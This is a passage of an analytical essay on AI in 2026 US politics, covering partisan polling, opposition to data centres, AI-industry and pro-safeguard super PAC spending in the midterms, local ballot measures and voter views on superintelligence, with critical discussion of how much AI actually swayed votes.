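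The label also hides disagreements among the people it describes. *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes a dispute over strategy (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Some advocates want to persuade companies to stop making AI more capable, while others want the companies they consider most responsible to stay in the lead, which requires those companies to keep building.

### Whether AI is becoming a partisan issue

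In early 2026, AI divided the parties less than most subjects did. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate it. The center also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. It is still very large, but naming two presidential candidates in a question encourages people to answer out of loyalty.

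By autumn there were more signs of a split, including the widening gap between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's polls. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which about 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27% wanted a pause. Among all adults in Politico's September poll, more wanted a pause than continued development. The two questions differed, but MAGA supporters seem to share Trump's view of a slowdown.

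MAGA supporters follow Trump less closely on data centres. In August he wrote that communities could only refuse them out of a wish to end up "backwards and poor". Two months later, 40% of MAGA supporters in CNBC's poll opposed a data centre within 10 miles of their home and 29% supported one. Among Democrats, 80% were opposed and 4% were in favour. Voters may defer to a president on competition with China and still object to a noisy data centre near their home.

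Politicians are divided differently. Newsweek scored every member of Congress on AI from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), using their votes and public statements. The two parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Data centres were therefore the clearest party division on AI in Congress at a time when the administration was attacking warnings about catastrophe.

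### What drove votes in the midterms

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won their biggest majority in Congress in half a century. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026), a report by the progressive pollsters Navigator Research, found that inflation and the cost of living mattered most to the 3,000 midterm voters surveyed. Health care, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran also influenced votes, but AI is not among the report's main findings. Exit polls by CBS News (2026) also found that economic issues had hurt the Republicans.

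Two polls that did ask about AI got very different results. In the discussion that Mills reported, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, called AI "literally the bottom option", with 1% naming it as what drove their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks cite a poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The results differ mostly because of the polls' formats. Voters in the second poll could call any number of things a major factor, and more of them named corruption, the cost of living and the war than AI and data centres.

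The 56% also depends on how many people were thinking of data centres. It probably comes from the exit poll in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Most voters who opposed one in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still voted predominantly Republican.

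### Races where AI was prominent

Alex Bores lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, the year's most expensive AI contest, after Leading the Future spent heavily against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, Stan reports, so the result was not a clear victory for opponents of AI rules.

Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, the industry's largest spending on a competitive general election. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, whose advertisements called her "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about Trump's data centre than about the cost of living. Public First, the network that wants stronger safeguards, called the election results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

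Other tallies support the same conclusion. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the next morning. Tomorrow Together, a committee that supports candidates who want to regulate AI and data centres, won all six races it spent money on. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) concluded that anger over data centres had helped Democrats.

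The national swing to the Democrats could have produced much of this. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those with money from the side that wants more safeguards. If voters had been punishing allies of the AI industry, the Republicans backed by the pro-safeguards side should have done better. Tomorrow Together may also have chosen candidates who were likely to win.

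Newsweek's claim that AI boosters were the most likely to lose has the same problem. It classed 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost as boosters, but that means little without knowing how many of the winners were boosters too. If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, a random 15 would include about 12 on average, and 13 or more about 40% of the time. In the Senate, only two of the five defeated Republicans had booster scores. A better test would be whether boosters lost more votes since the previous election than sceptics of the same party in similar districts.

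Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both turned against data centres, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won, which suggests how little one position can decide. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres, but they were also running in a very good year for their party. Hiscott and Hendrycks, who would have reason to claim a victory for AI safety, say it is unclear how much AI affected the results for Congress.

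### Votes about data centres, jobs and AGI

Voters sided with opponents of data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. They approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so the results exaggerate how united the country is against data centres. But the opposition isn't confined to one party. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who took part in the discussion that Mills reported, said that Democrats and Republicans in the areas that passed restrictions had voted in much the same way.

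Most of the reasons people gave for opposing data centres, such as higher electricity bills, water use and environmental damage, had nothing to do with AGI. People in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some suspected that companies would use them for surveillance. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, tied the issue to "costs and corruption", because builders got tax breaks while voters paid more for power. Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, nearly three times what AI safety groups and donors had spent on candidates by mid-October.

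Persily thinks broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings, and that executives' warnings about job losses and other dangers had worsened those anxieties. If so, fear of AGI may have influenced some votes about zoning and water. To find out how much, a pollster would have to ask voters in those places to explain their choice in their own words before suggesting any reasons.

People talked about losing work to AI, but candidates had few proposals to address it. Young union members in Michigan told Mamo that they worried about going into debt to learn skills that AI might make useless. In the Annenberg survey, 41% of workers worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The share was 50% among Democrats and 32% among Republicans. Mamo admitted that nobody yet had robust policies, and that it would be hard even to prove that automation had caused a layoff.

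AGI was not the deciding issue in any major contest, although many voters had an opinion about it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a late September survey of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, the firm that had polled for the Future of Life Institute a year earlier. The survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. It found that 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Voters with both views could vote against a data centre in November, but no ballot measure in the 41 local contests let them vote on whether anyone should build superintelligence.
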